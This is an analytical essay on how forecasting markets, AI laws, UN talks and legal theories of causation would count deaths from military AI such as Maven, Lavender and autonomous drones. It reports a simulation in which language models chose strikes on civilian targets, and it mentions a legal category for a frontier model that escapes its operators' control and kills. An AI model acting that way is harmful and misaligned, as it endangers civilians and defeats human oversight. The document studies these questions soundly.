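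None of the 21 cells is marked "met". Seventeen are marked "not met", for several reasons, and the other four depend on a missing fact or an undefined word.

The Minab strike seems the strongest candidate under the Metaculus malfunction question, but it doesn't qualify. It was a single event that killed at least 157 people, well above the question's threshold, and nobody has shown that the Americans meant to hit a school. However, one would expect Maven to recommend a site that American records listed as a military one. Its failure to flag the outdated record was arguably unexpected, since some staff had reportedly relied on it for that. The negligence clause would still rule the strike out, because people had left the record uncorrected for years, whether or not commanders also bypassed warnings.

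Carlini's wording gives the same result for a different reason. American procedure includes a lawyer's review and a commander's approval, and the Pentagon knew that Maven was fallible. The original mistake at Minab was human, so AI wouldn't be the primary cause even if a review lasting minutes is too short to count. The objection that the review was too short has more force in Gaza, where officers spent about 20 seconds on a name and the doubtful judgement came from Lavender itself.

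The Manifold market on 100 lives is the only one of the seven that Minab might satisfy. At $10 million per death, 157 deaths come to $1.57 billion, above the market's threshold. The strike on a school seems to have been unintended. Given the creator's answer about neglected checks, a human failure to check would not rule it out. The remaining question is whether the strike would have happened without AI, which depends on whether planners would have hit the compound that same morning from their older target lists.

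The market might resolve "no" for two smaller reasons. A later clarification excludes cases where people planned the disaster and AI served only as a research assistant, which might describe Maven's role. The market also requires a sufficiently advanced model. The language model Claude would surely qualify, but nobody has connected it with the school's record, and much of Maven is older and narrower software.

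The death count is too low for the market on 1,000 deaths to resolve yes, even if its other conditions were met. A much larger investigation could change that if it tied many wrongly chosen targets in Iran to Maven, since deaths in a clearly linked chain can be added together. The findings would also have to be published, so the Pentagon's review of Minab can't settle the market while it is withheld.

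One death would have been enough for the market on 2025 incidents, but the Tomahawks hit the building their crews aimed at, so this was not a mistake by autonomous equipment. The people who supplied the target made the mistake, and the criteria exclude operators' errors. The rogue-AI market excludes Minab for three reasons: it was an act of war, people reportedly knew of a risk and ignored it, and the toll is far below a million. The massive-catastrophe market counts deaths in a conflict, but it would take more than 5,000 strikes as deadly as Minab to reach the threshold.

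For Gaza, the market on 1,000 deaths is the hardest to score. Strikes on people Lavender had marked probably killed that many, and the army followed the software's recommendations, which is the kind of involvement the criteria describe. But no published report gives a toll for those strikes or explicitly names AI as a primary cause of that many deaths. The market's creator promises a good-faith judgement in borderline cases, and honest people could disagree about this one.

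The cell for Ukraine is undecidable because of the drone strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. If Russia's operators wanted to kill whoever was there, the drone hit its intended target and the strike doesn't count as an incident. If they wanted to blow up the propane tanks, the drone missed them and killed three people by mistake. The two Russian soldiers reportedly killed near Bakhmut would not count, because they were intended targets.

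Experts seem to have read the Forecasting Research Institute's 50-death question narrowly as well. The institute ran its survey about three months after Minab, when newspapers had reported that Maven supplied targets for the campaign. Assuming that the event would happen by 2050, its experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave only a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Most of them evidently did not think that the school strike had settled the question, though Bloomberg had not yet reported that Maven recommended the site.

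### How much the wording moves the probabilities

The market that counts deaths from conflict stood at 32% for a million deaths before 2030. The rogue-AI market, which excludes war, stood at 3% for the same number of deaths by 2030.

War explains only part of the difference between the prices. The massive-catastrophe market can also resolve "yes" on $100 billion in damage, and its criteria don't expressly exclude stock market losses. When the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion. A trader who expected something similar could have bought "yes" without expecting anyone to die. The prices are also from about a year apart, and only eight people had traded in the rogue-AI market.

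Two markets without a money threshold avoid the first problem. In April 2025, the series with the exception for authorised orders put a million deaths before 2040 at 25%. The separate periods in the rogue-AI market added up to 15% by 2040 (3% + 7% + 5%). Both exclude much of what armies do, but the rogue-AI market also excludes all risks that the operators knew about, so its price is lower, as expected.

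The pattern for 1,000 deaths is similar. The market that names weapons and counts deaths for which people share the blame was at 73% for a deadline at the end of 2035. The series that excludes authorised orders was at 60%, although its deadline was about four years later. Metaculus users gave 40% to a malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion by the end of 2031. This order fits the differences in wording, but the different deadlines and groups of forecasters could also have produced it.

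These markets are too small for a gap of a few points to mean much. In early 2025 an older Manifold series, with much the same exception for authorised orders, put 10,000 deaths before 2029 at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55%. The first figure can't be higher than the second, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A few months later the newer series put 10,000 deaths before 2040 at only 36%, 20 points lower despite the longer period. The rogue-AI questions are also inconsistent. One copy of Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, with three traders, gave 10% for the years before 2040, compared with the 15% total above. A version with a 2045 deadline, also with three traders, gave 24%.

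The money clause might also explain why the Metaculus malfunction question is at 80%. A billion dollars is a low bar for a failure in finance or computing, and such a failure need not kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has half the number of deaths but a hundred times the damage. Its experts gave 62% by 2050 and, if the event happens, a quarter of that chance by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

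For superforecasters, who gave 70% by 2050, the same calculation comes to about 18%. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, but both results are far below 80%. If the Metaculus forecasters had mostly been expecting deaths, the institute's lower death threshold should have produced a higher number.

The money clause can't be the whole explanation. Metaculus users also gave 40% to the version with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, which is harder to meet on both counts than the institute's question. Its malfunction requirement makes it harder still. The two groups must disagree about the risk itself or about what kind of event would qualify, and nobody can tell which from the percentages.

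The clearest view of the effect of war comes from a forecaster who showed the sum. In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within the decade, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived. Without superintelligence the chance of a million deaths was 20%, and the examples given were a war fought with AI and deliberate misuse:

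0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

Without the second term, someone with the same beliefs would give 28%. Under a rule that excluded war, the figure would be even lower, because the 70% also assumes that wars fought with AI count.

Samotsvety let one event count under several headings to avoid choosing between causes. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count as AI, as a biological weapon and as war. Even so, one of its forecasters was unsure whether a war caused by AI belonged under the AI heading. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others answered that the main routes without AI were still large risks.

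## Laws that set death thresholds and leave out the military

Legislators have written rules much like the forecasters', but theirs require companies to tell a government when people die. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them would have required anyone to report the Minab school strike. The AI Act's military exemption would have excluded it, and other clauses in the two state laws would have done so even without a military exemption.

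### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the lowest threshold, at one death. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health or certain other kinds of damage. The OECD's definition also includes indirect links. If the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories, its provider (usually the company that made it) must report the death to the authorities of the country where it happened within ten days of learning of it.

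A faulty target list that led to the bombing of a school would easily fit this definition. But Article 2 excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including contractors. If a European air force repeated the Minab strike, it would not have to be reported under this exclusion. The actual strike would not have been covered anyway, because it happened in Iran and the reporting duty was not yet in force.

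Under the Act's preamble, an army's use of a civilian product is outside the Act. This mostly settles the doubt that the word "exclusively" raises about products like Claude, which both offices and armies use. A lawyer could still make a weak argument that makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents from military use, because that reporting duty is separate and the exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. The argument is weak because the Act defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI system.

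The preamble also gives the reasons for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the preamble describes public international law as the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

### California and New York

The two state laws cover frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) now use nearly the same definitions. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

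New York originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths, compared with 50 or more in California, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's legislature rewrote the law in 2026, and both states now require more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because injuries count, an incident with ten people dead and 41 seriously injured would meet the threshold.

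The death toll is only one of several conditions in the law's definition of a "catastrophic risk". The table applies that definition, from the text published by the New York State Senate, to Minab as if the law had been in force.

| Condition | Minab |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Met: at least 157 dead |
| A single incident | Met |
| A frontier model materially contributed | Not shown: nobody has connected Claude with the school's record |
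| The model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control | Not met: people reviewed and approved the strike |
| The harm did not come from lawful activity of the federal government | Disputed: a UN mission found grounds to suspect a war crime |

The fourth condition is decisive because it would exclude Minab even if investigators proved that Claude had picked the school. When the model's own conduct is at issue, it requires that the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and that the conduct was a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

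Someone could argue that a 20-second check like the ones in Gaza was not meaningful oversight, but the second part of the definition would still be a problem. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has normally not committed murder, and neither has one who attacks a school he honestly mistook for a naval building. A fully autonomous drone that killed 60 soldiers as its operators intended would therefore fall outside the definition.

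The third condition excludes even more of the deaths in Gaza and Ukraine. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Lavender, Maven's image-recognition models and the guidance models on small drones are narrow programs that were almost certainly trained with far fewer. Even if both states removed their federal exemption, they would not require a report on a strike that used only such software.

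That exemption also covers only lawful federal government activity, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53. If the Minab strike was a war crime, the exemption wouldn't cover it, and a state official would have to judge the legality of an American air strike to decide whether a company owed a report. The exemption doesn't cover foreign armies, so whether a strike by Israel or Ukraine using an American frontier model counted under the law would depend on its other conditions.

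New York's law could still cover a military death in one case. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The loss-of-control category has no threshold of 50, and the federal exemption applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk. If a frontier model flying a military drone escaped its operators' control and killed one soldier, the law as written would require a report, though secrecy rules might prevent the company from filing it.

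The company that trained the model would have to report. The Pentagon would not, and neither would a firm such as Palantir that built the model into its own product, unless that firm had also trained a frontier model. New York gives the developer 72 hours after it concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may never learn what happened there. Members of the public can also send New York a report, but officials don't have to review it.

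The public would see very little of this. New York exempts the reports from its freedom-of-information law, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2028, will contain only anonymised and combined information. The statute doesn't require the summaries to include the number of deaths.

There is little documentation of why the states exempted the military, but two reasons seem plausible. The US Constitution gives the conduct of war to the federal government, so a state that tried to supervise air strikes would probably lose in court. Reports on targeting could also reveal secrets. New York already lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security.

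A better reason for treating war separately, which also applies in Europe, is that armies kill people on purpose. In a hospital or on a road, a death is a sign that something may have gone wrong, so a law can use it to trigger a report. In war, a rule requiring a report for every death linked to AI would produce one after every successful attack, and regulators would have to search these reports for mistakes. This is a good argument against giving the job to a consumer-safety regulator, but a weak one against keeping a count, since a count of AI-assisted deaths would need to include the intended ones.

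### What the law of war asks for

The law of war governs the military activity that these statutes leave out. Its main rule for a strike like the one in Minab is the duty to take precautions in attack, set out in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, avoid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The US, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard the core of this duty as customary law, which binds every state.

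The duty to take precautions concerns what attackers do, given what they could have known. Lawyers assessing compliance therefore need to know what the commander expected and what checks were possible. The number of dead is evidence but doesn't settle the question, because an army can take every feasible precaution and still kill a hundred civilians, or take none and by luck kill nobody. If software makes a better check feasible, attackers may have to use it, and if it is known to be unreliable, relying on it alone may be a breach.

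The law of war does not treat machines as possible culprits either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, says that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A court applying that principle can convict an officer or find a state responsible without deciding whether the deaths were AI-caused.

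Under the Geneva Conventions, a party to a war that finds an enemy soldier's body must record what it can about the person's identity and cause of death. The duty covers only bodies in that party's hands, and an army that attacks from the air seldom has them. The purpose is to inform families, so "cause" means a wound or an illness, not the process that selected the target.

Military inquiries come closer to a count. In 2017 Congress required the Pentagon to report every year on operations that had killed or injured civilians, with the date, place and estimated toll of each, but not to say whether AI had been involved. The inquiries behind such figures leave out enemy soldiers, so they would miss most of the people AI-guided drones kill in a war like Ukraine's. They also depend on what the command chooses to examine. Airwars found no assessment that looked at the targeting technology. The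 Pentagon's reviewers reportedly did look at it in the Minab case, but the Pentagon has withheld their findings.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group's draft of December 2025 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. That would include the Harpy and probably the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. It would exclude Lavender and Maven, because people approved their recommendations.

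Campaigners distinguish autonomous weapons from other military AI, but not always consistently. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are used, and puts Iran and Gaza under "military AI more broadly". Three months later, the group's director criticised the outcome of the talks and described "AI in the targeting cycle" as part of autonomous weapons technology.

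Even for autonomous weapons, the draft called for little record-keeping. States would need effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations of the law of war, so lawful killings wouldn't count. Because the mechanisms would be internal, states wouldn't have to publish anything.

A later draft, from July 2026, required the weapons' functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability could have given investigators a log of what the software detected and why it attacked, which is the evidence missing from the reported killings near Bakhmut. The final report, which the group adopted by consensus in early September, dropped all four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations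 Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

The July draft already lacked two rules that the ICRC wanted. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would let the remaining autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon. The first rule would have banned the reported Bakhmut attack on soldiers, and the second would have banned sending an autonomous drone against a gas station.

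At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued that no new rules were necessary. Its delegate said that existing law fully applied to weapons with AI, that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, and that such weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate replied that the agreed report fell well short of his country's hopes, but he wanted it to become the basis for negotiating a treaty. By then, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch.

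The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision that a majority supports. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, followed the review conference in November. According to his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), most states began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the text proposed only to negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions, without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

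Løvold is partisan, and much of the bargaining took place in private. But the Associated Press, in a report published by ABC News, also found no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty. Over the next two years, states could still add a duty to publish deaths from autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States would both have to agree.

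## Does human approval make the human, and not the AI, the cause?

Human approval is the most common reason for leaving a death out of a count. The UN's draft on autonomous weapons excludes Lavender and Maven because people approve what they recommend. New York's law covers a model's own conduct only where meaningful human oversight is missing, and Carlini's question doesn't treat AI as the primary cause if a person reviewed its work. The reasoning behind such rules usually runs like this:

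1. An officer could have refused the strike but chose to order it.
2. A free choice, made with knowledge of the facts, breaks the chain of causes that leads back to earlier events.
3. The software's recommendation was one of those earlier events.
4. So the officer caused the deaths, and the software was only a tool.

The argument relies on the assumptions that officers who approve strikes know the relevant facts and that a death has only one cause.

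### How a later choice can break the chain

The idea of a chain-breaking choice comes mainly from *Causation in the Law*, a 1959 book by the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wanted to explain how courts pick out the cause of a harm from everything that led to it. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, quotes their rule that a "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" can end an earlier person's causal connection with a result, but only if the later person is exploiting the situation that the earlier one created.

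Hart and Honoré gave the example of a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are about to die, B, who isn't working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré regarded B as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would have named A. Psychologists later tested versions of this story on volunteers, who also gave more causal importance to a person who revived the fire than to the wind.

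In the military version, the software takes A's place and the officer takes B's. Courts developed the doctrine for cases involving two people, so it applies to software only by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions that English and American courts generally require for a later act to break the causal chain. An officer's approval meets only some of them.

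| Condition for breaking the chain | An officer approving a target that software proposed |
|---|---|
| The act comes after the earlier event | Met |
| The earlier actor did not supply the motive | Doubtful: the officer already wanted to kill militants, but the software supplied the reason to kill this man |
| The person intends the harm or is at least reckless about it | Met if the target is a militant; usually not met if the officer honestly mistook a civilian for one |
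| No threat, necessity or legal duty compels the person | Doubtful: soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders |
| The person is a responsible adult | Met |

Under the legal doctrine, a merely negligent act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, so if an officer carelessly misses the software's mistake, that mistake still counts as a cause. Under the Metaculus malfunction question, by contrast, human negligence is a reason to exclude a disaster.

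The requirement that the act be informed matters even more. If B thinks the can holds water and is trying to put the fire out, few people would call B the cause and ignore whoever filled the can with petrol. An officer who approves a strike on a bakery because software has labelled it an arms depot is in the same position. According to Summers, experiments tend to confirm that ordinary people also require an act to be informed before they call it the cause. He found no experiments on whether an act under pressure counts as free.

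If the officer's orders left little freedom, the commander who decided to attack everyone on the list may still have acted freely and with good information. But that decision started the chain of events, and the software added a particular man's name afterward. Only an act that came after the name was added could break the causal chain from the software to his death.

English and American law once had a "last wrongdoer" rule. If several attackers, acting separately, mortally wounded the same victim one after another, only the last counted as the legal cause of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this among the rules that courts adopted for policy reasons, not as descriptions of what caused what. A rule that excludes every human-approved strike from the count of AI-caused deaths is similar. It may be convenient, but it doesn't show that the earlier steps had no effect.

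### A death can have several causes

The but-for test allows many causes for one event. If a family would have lived had the software not listed their house, and would also have lived had the officer refused the strike, the listing and the approval are both causes of their deaths. Courts also recognise two causes when they hold two careless drivers fully liable for one crash. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to a military practice of relying on the system's automatic settings.

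The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if one of the fires had been absent, so neither passes the test, but courts reject the conclusion that the house burned down without a cause.

Something similar can easily happen in targeting. Suppose Lavender lists a man, an analyst's file also names him, and the officer reads both and would have approved the strike based on either one alone. In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré described the same difficulty with advice. People often decide for several reasons at once, and nobody can be sure that they would have decided differently without one of them.

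In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which built on a largely identical test by Hart and Honoré, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Under this test, an event is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that all really held and that were together enough to bring about the result, but would not have been enough without the event.

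One set of conditions sufficient to kill the man with two entries against him contains Lavender's listing, an officer willing to approve anyone on the list, a crew ready to bomb, and the man being at home. Without the listing, the rest of that set would not have killed him, so the listing is a cause. The same reasoning makes the analyst's file a cause in a second set, where it replaces the listing. The officer's approval is also a cause, because a ready crew and a man at home were not enough without it.

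The order of events still matters. If the officer approved the strike from Lavender's list and never opened the analyst's file, only the listing was a cause, just as a second fire doesn't destroy a house that has already burned down. Under the but-for test, whether Maven's recommendation was a cause of the Minab strike depends on whether planners would have hit the compound that morning without it. Under the NESS test, the recommendation was a cause if planners acted on it, even if their older lists would have led them to the same building at the same time. It wasn't a cause if they worked only from the older lists.

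Fumerton and Kress (2001) say most scholars regard Wright's version as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, but it has two weaknesses here. It counts almost everything as a cause, including the satellite that photographed the street and the fuel in the aircraft, so whoever keeps the count must still decide which causes are worth recording. It also requires somebody to judge what was "enough" to produce a human decision, and Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the objection that human decisions don't follow settled patterns. This second problem shrinks when officers approve nearly every name, because a listing is then nearly enough to get a man killed, but it is much harder to say the listing was enough when they often refuse.

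The NESS test is better for explaining how a particular man died, but the but-for test is still better for estimating how many deaths AI added, because the NESS test would count a man whom the army would have killed anyway on the analyst's evidence. Neither test ranks causes, so a rule about the "primary" cause needs a separate way to compare a listing with an approval. Some theorists think causation comes in degrees, but they haven't agreed on how to measure it.

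Calling the software a tool also doesn't settle whether it caused the deaths. Statistics on firearm deaths include murders, even though a person pulled the trigger in each one. Unlike a rifle, a target-recommendation system affects the choice of whom to kill, so a closer comparison is an informant who gives the army a name. If the name is wrong, most people would say the false tip helped cause the death, even though an officer approved the strike.

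A simulation suggests how much the choice of software can matter. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models make military decisions in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 with no officer to stop them, so the numbers don't predict how any real system would behave. But if these models were proposing targets, an officer using Llama 3.1 could receive almost four times as many proposals for unlawful strikes as an officer using Gemini 2.5.

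### When is approval informed?

One of the Israeli officers in the +972 investigation said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, reviewing the whole list once would take:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

One officer working eight hours a day would finish the list in about 26 days, and ten officers would need less than three. At half an hour per name, the same ten officers would need about 231 days. These figures combine the list's reported peak length with one man's account of his own work, so they illustrate the pace but are not a record of what the army did.

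In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that the reports of reviews lasting seconds are likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. Their only source is a 2024 Washington Post article. Reviews could also have lasted seconds even if commanders chose the level of confidence, because a commander who is satisfied with 90% accuracy may decide that longer reviews aren't worth the time. The commander would then be making an informed decision about how many mistakes to tolerate, but the officer's decision about each man would still be uninformed.

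What the officer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. The reported check, whether the target was a man, would miss most of the errors that the Israeli sources described.

| Error | Does checking the target's sex catch it? | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is using a militant's old phone | Yes | |
| A militant's brother or son is using it | No | Comparing the voice with a recording of the militant |
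| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Comparing identity numbers, relatives or addresses |
| The software has learned to treat civil defence workers as militants | No | Looking at why it marked the man |
| The man is a militant but has moved house | No | Confirming his location just before the strike |
| Several other families are sheltering in the house | No | Watching the house |

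Even if half of the roughly 3,700 wrongly listed people had been women, the check would have left about 1,850 of them on the list, all men. The true number would probably be higher, because software trained on members of all-male armed groups should mark far more men than women.

An officer can approve a strike knowing one important fact but mistaken about another. If the target really was a militant, an officer who approved the deaths of up to 15 civilians knew the strike might kill the man's family, and Hart and Honoré's rule applies most clearly. If the target was a civil defence worker, the officer still knew the family might die but wrongly believed the target was a militant. Anyone who excludes deaths from the AI-caused count because an informed person approved them should therefore treat these two strikes differently, even if the officer spent 20 seconds on each.

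To make an informed decision about the man, the officer would need to see why the software marked him and have some evidence from another source. The officer would also need a real chance to refuse. The IDF's published rules require an independent examination of this kind. If units followed them, the case for treating the human as the cause is much stronger than the six officers' accounts suggest.

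### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after they answered, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

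Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, and extensive knowledge less willing.

These percentages include people who switched to the right answer, so they aren't error rates. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. A well-tested human analyst also persuaded people slightly more often than a well-tested AI did, so some of the apparent trust in machines may be trust in advisers of any kind.

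In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

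The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This may not show too little trust in AI, because the figure seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to switch. The number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included.

The difference between cadets and civilians is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They were also volunteers who took the survey three years after the civilians. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

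The experiments also differ from an approval in Gaza because every participant looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before hearing the advice. An officer working through Lavender's list saw a name only after the software had proposed it, so he had no earlier judgement of his own to defend. This difference probably makes the participants look more independent than such an officer would be. Wood and colleagues add that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting.

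Accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%) when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. That is reasonable if the assurance is true. But it means a commander who tells officers the software is 90% accurate has already influenced how closely they will check it.

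People can also make a deadly mistake by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The human approval argument fits this case well, but it fits much less well when the machine supplies false information and the crew accepts it.

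### Who is to blame

Some people resist calling AI a cause because they fear it would excuse the humans involved. Philosophers have worried about this since at least 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns may do things its makers and operators couldn't predict. If people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, nobody is responsible for those things, since a machine can't be held responsible either.

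Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a case in which such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

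A target-recommendation system doesn't leave this gap in responsibility, because an officer approves each strike and can be blamed for it. The danger is that the officer takes too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human in a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers. An officer who has 20 seconds per name, orders not to look further and superiors demanding more targets fits this description closely. Treating the person who approved a strike as the cause of the deaths makes the problem worse, because it singles out the person who may have had the least control.

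The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that commanders who adopt a system remain responsible for what it does. Ordinary law supports this. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can be responsible for a harm because they caused it or because they bear the risk that something else will cause it. Employers are responsible for their employees' mistakes, and the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bites even if the owner couldn't predict whom it would bite. A commander who adopts a list with a known error rate of 10% can't tell which names are wrong but can expect thousands of errors.

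This reply works best for compensation and state responsibility. It is weaker for criminal punishment, which usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A commander whom developers had misled about the error rate might have none of these. But the commander can still be to blame even if an officer pressed the button. Similarly, when procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to decisions by senior command, not to the individual operator's bias.

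The law already treats cause and blame as separate questions. According to Honoré, vehicles and fires can cause harm, but only people and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also separates what caused a harm from who is legally responsible and who is ultimately liable. For one death in Gaza, Lavender's listing and an officer's approval might both be causes, the general who shortened the checks might be most to blame, and the state might owe compensation.

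The fear that states will use their software to avoid responsibility is still reasonable. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that responsibility is split among designers, engineers, officers and political leaders so that none of them is fully accountable for the decision, and states can then blame civilian deaths on algorithmic error. The article is openly partisan, and so far the armies concerned have mostly done the opposite. The IDF plays down what Lavender does and stresses that people decide, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed Maven. An army that wants to keep its software out of the discussion benefits from a rule that leaves AI out of the record whenever a human approved the strike.

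Psychology supports Radeljić's argument more than the armies' behaviour does. Summers describes an experiment in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not, though both groups usually do. One assistant and one professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist none for an important message. Participants rated the statement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor, who had broken the rule, and −1.2 for the assistant, who had not. Researchers disagree about whether people blame the professor first and then call him the cause, but many readers would probably take a headline about deaths "caused by AI" as a statement about fault.

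A record can guard against this by listing people's decisions alongside the software's role. If planners acted on Maven's recommendation, an entry for Minab could list Maven as a cause of the deaths under the NESS test. The same entry could name the officials who left the old label in the database, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings and the officer who approved the strike.

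## Should killing that goes as intended count as an AI disaster?

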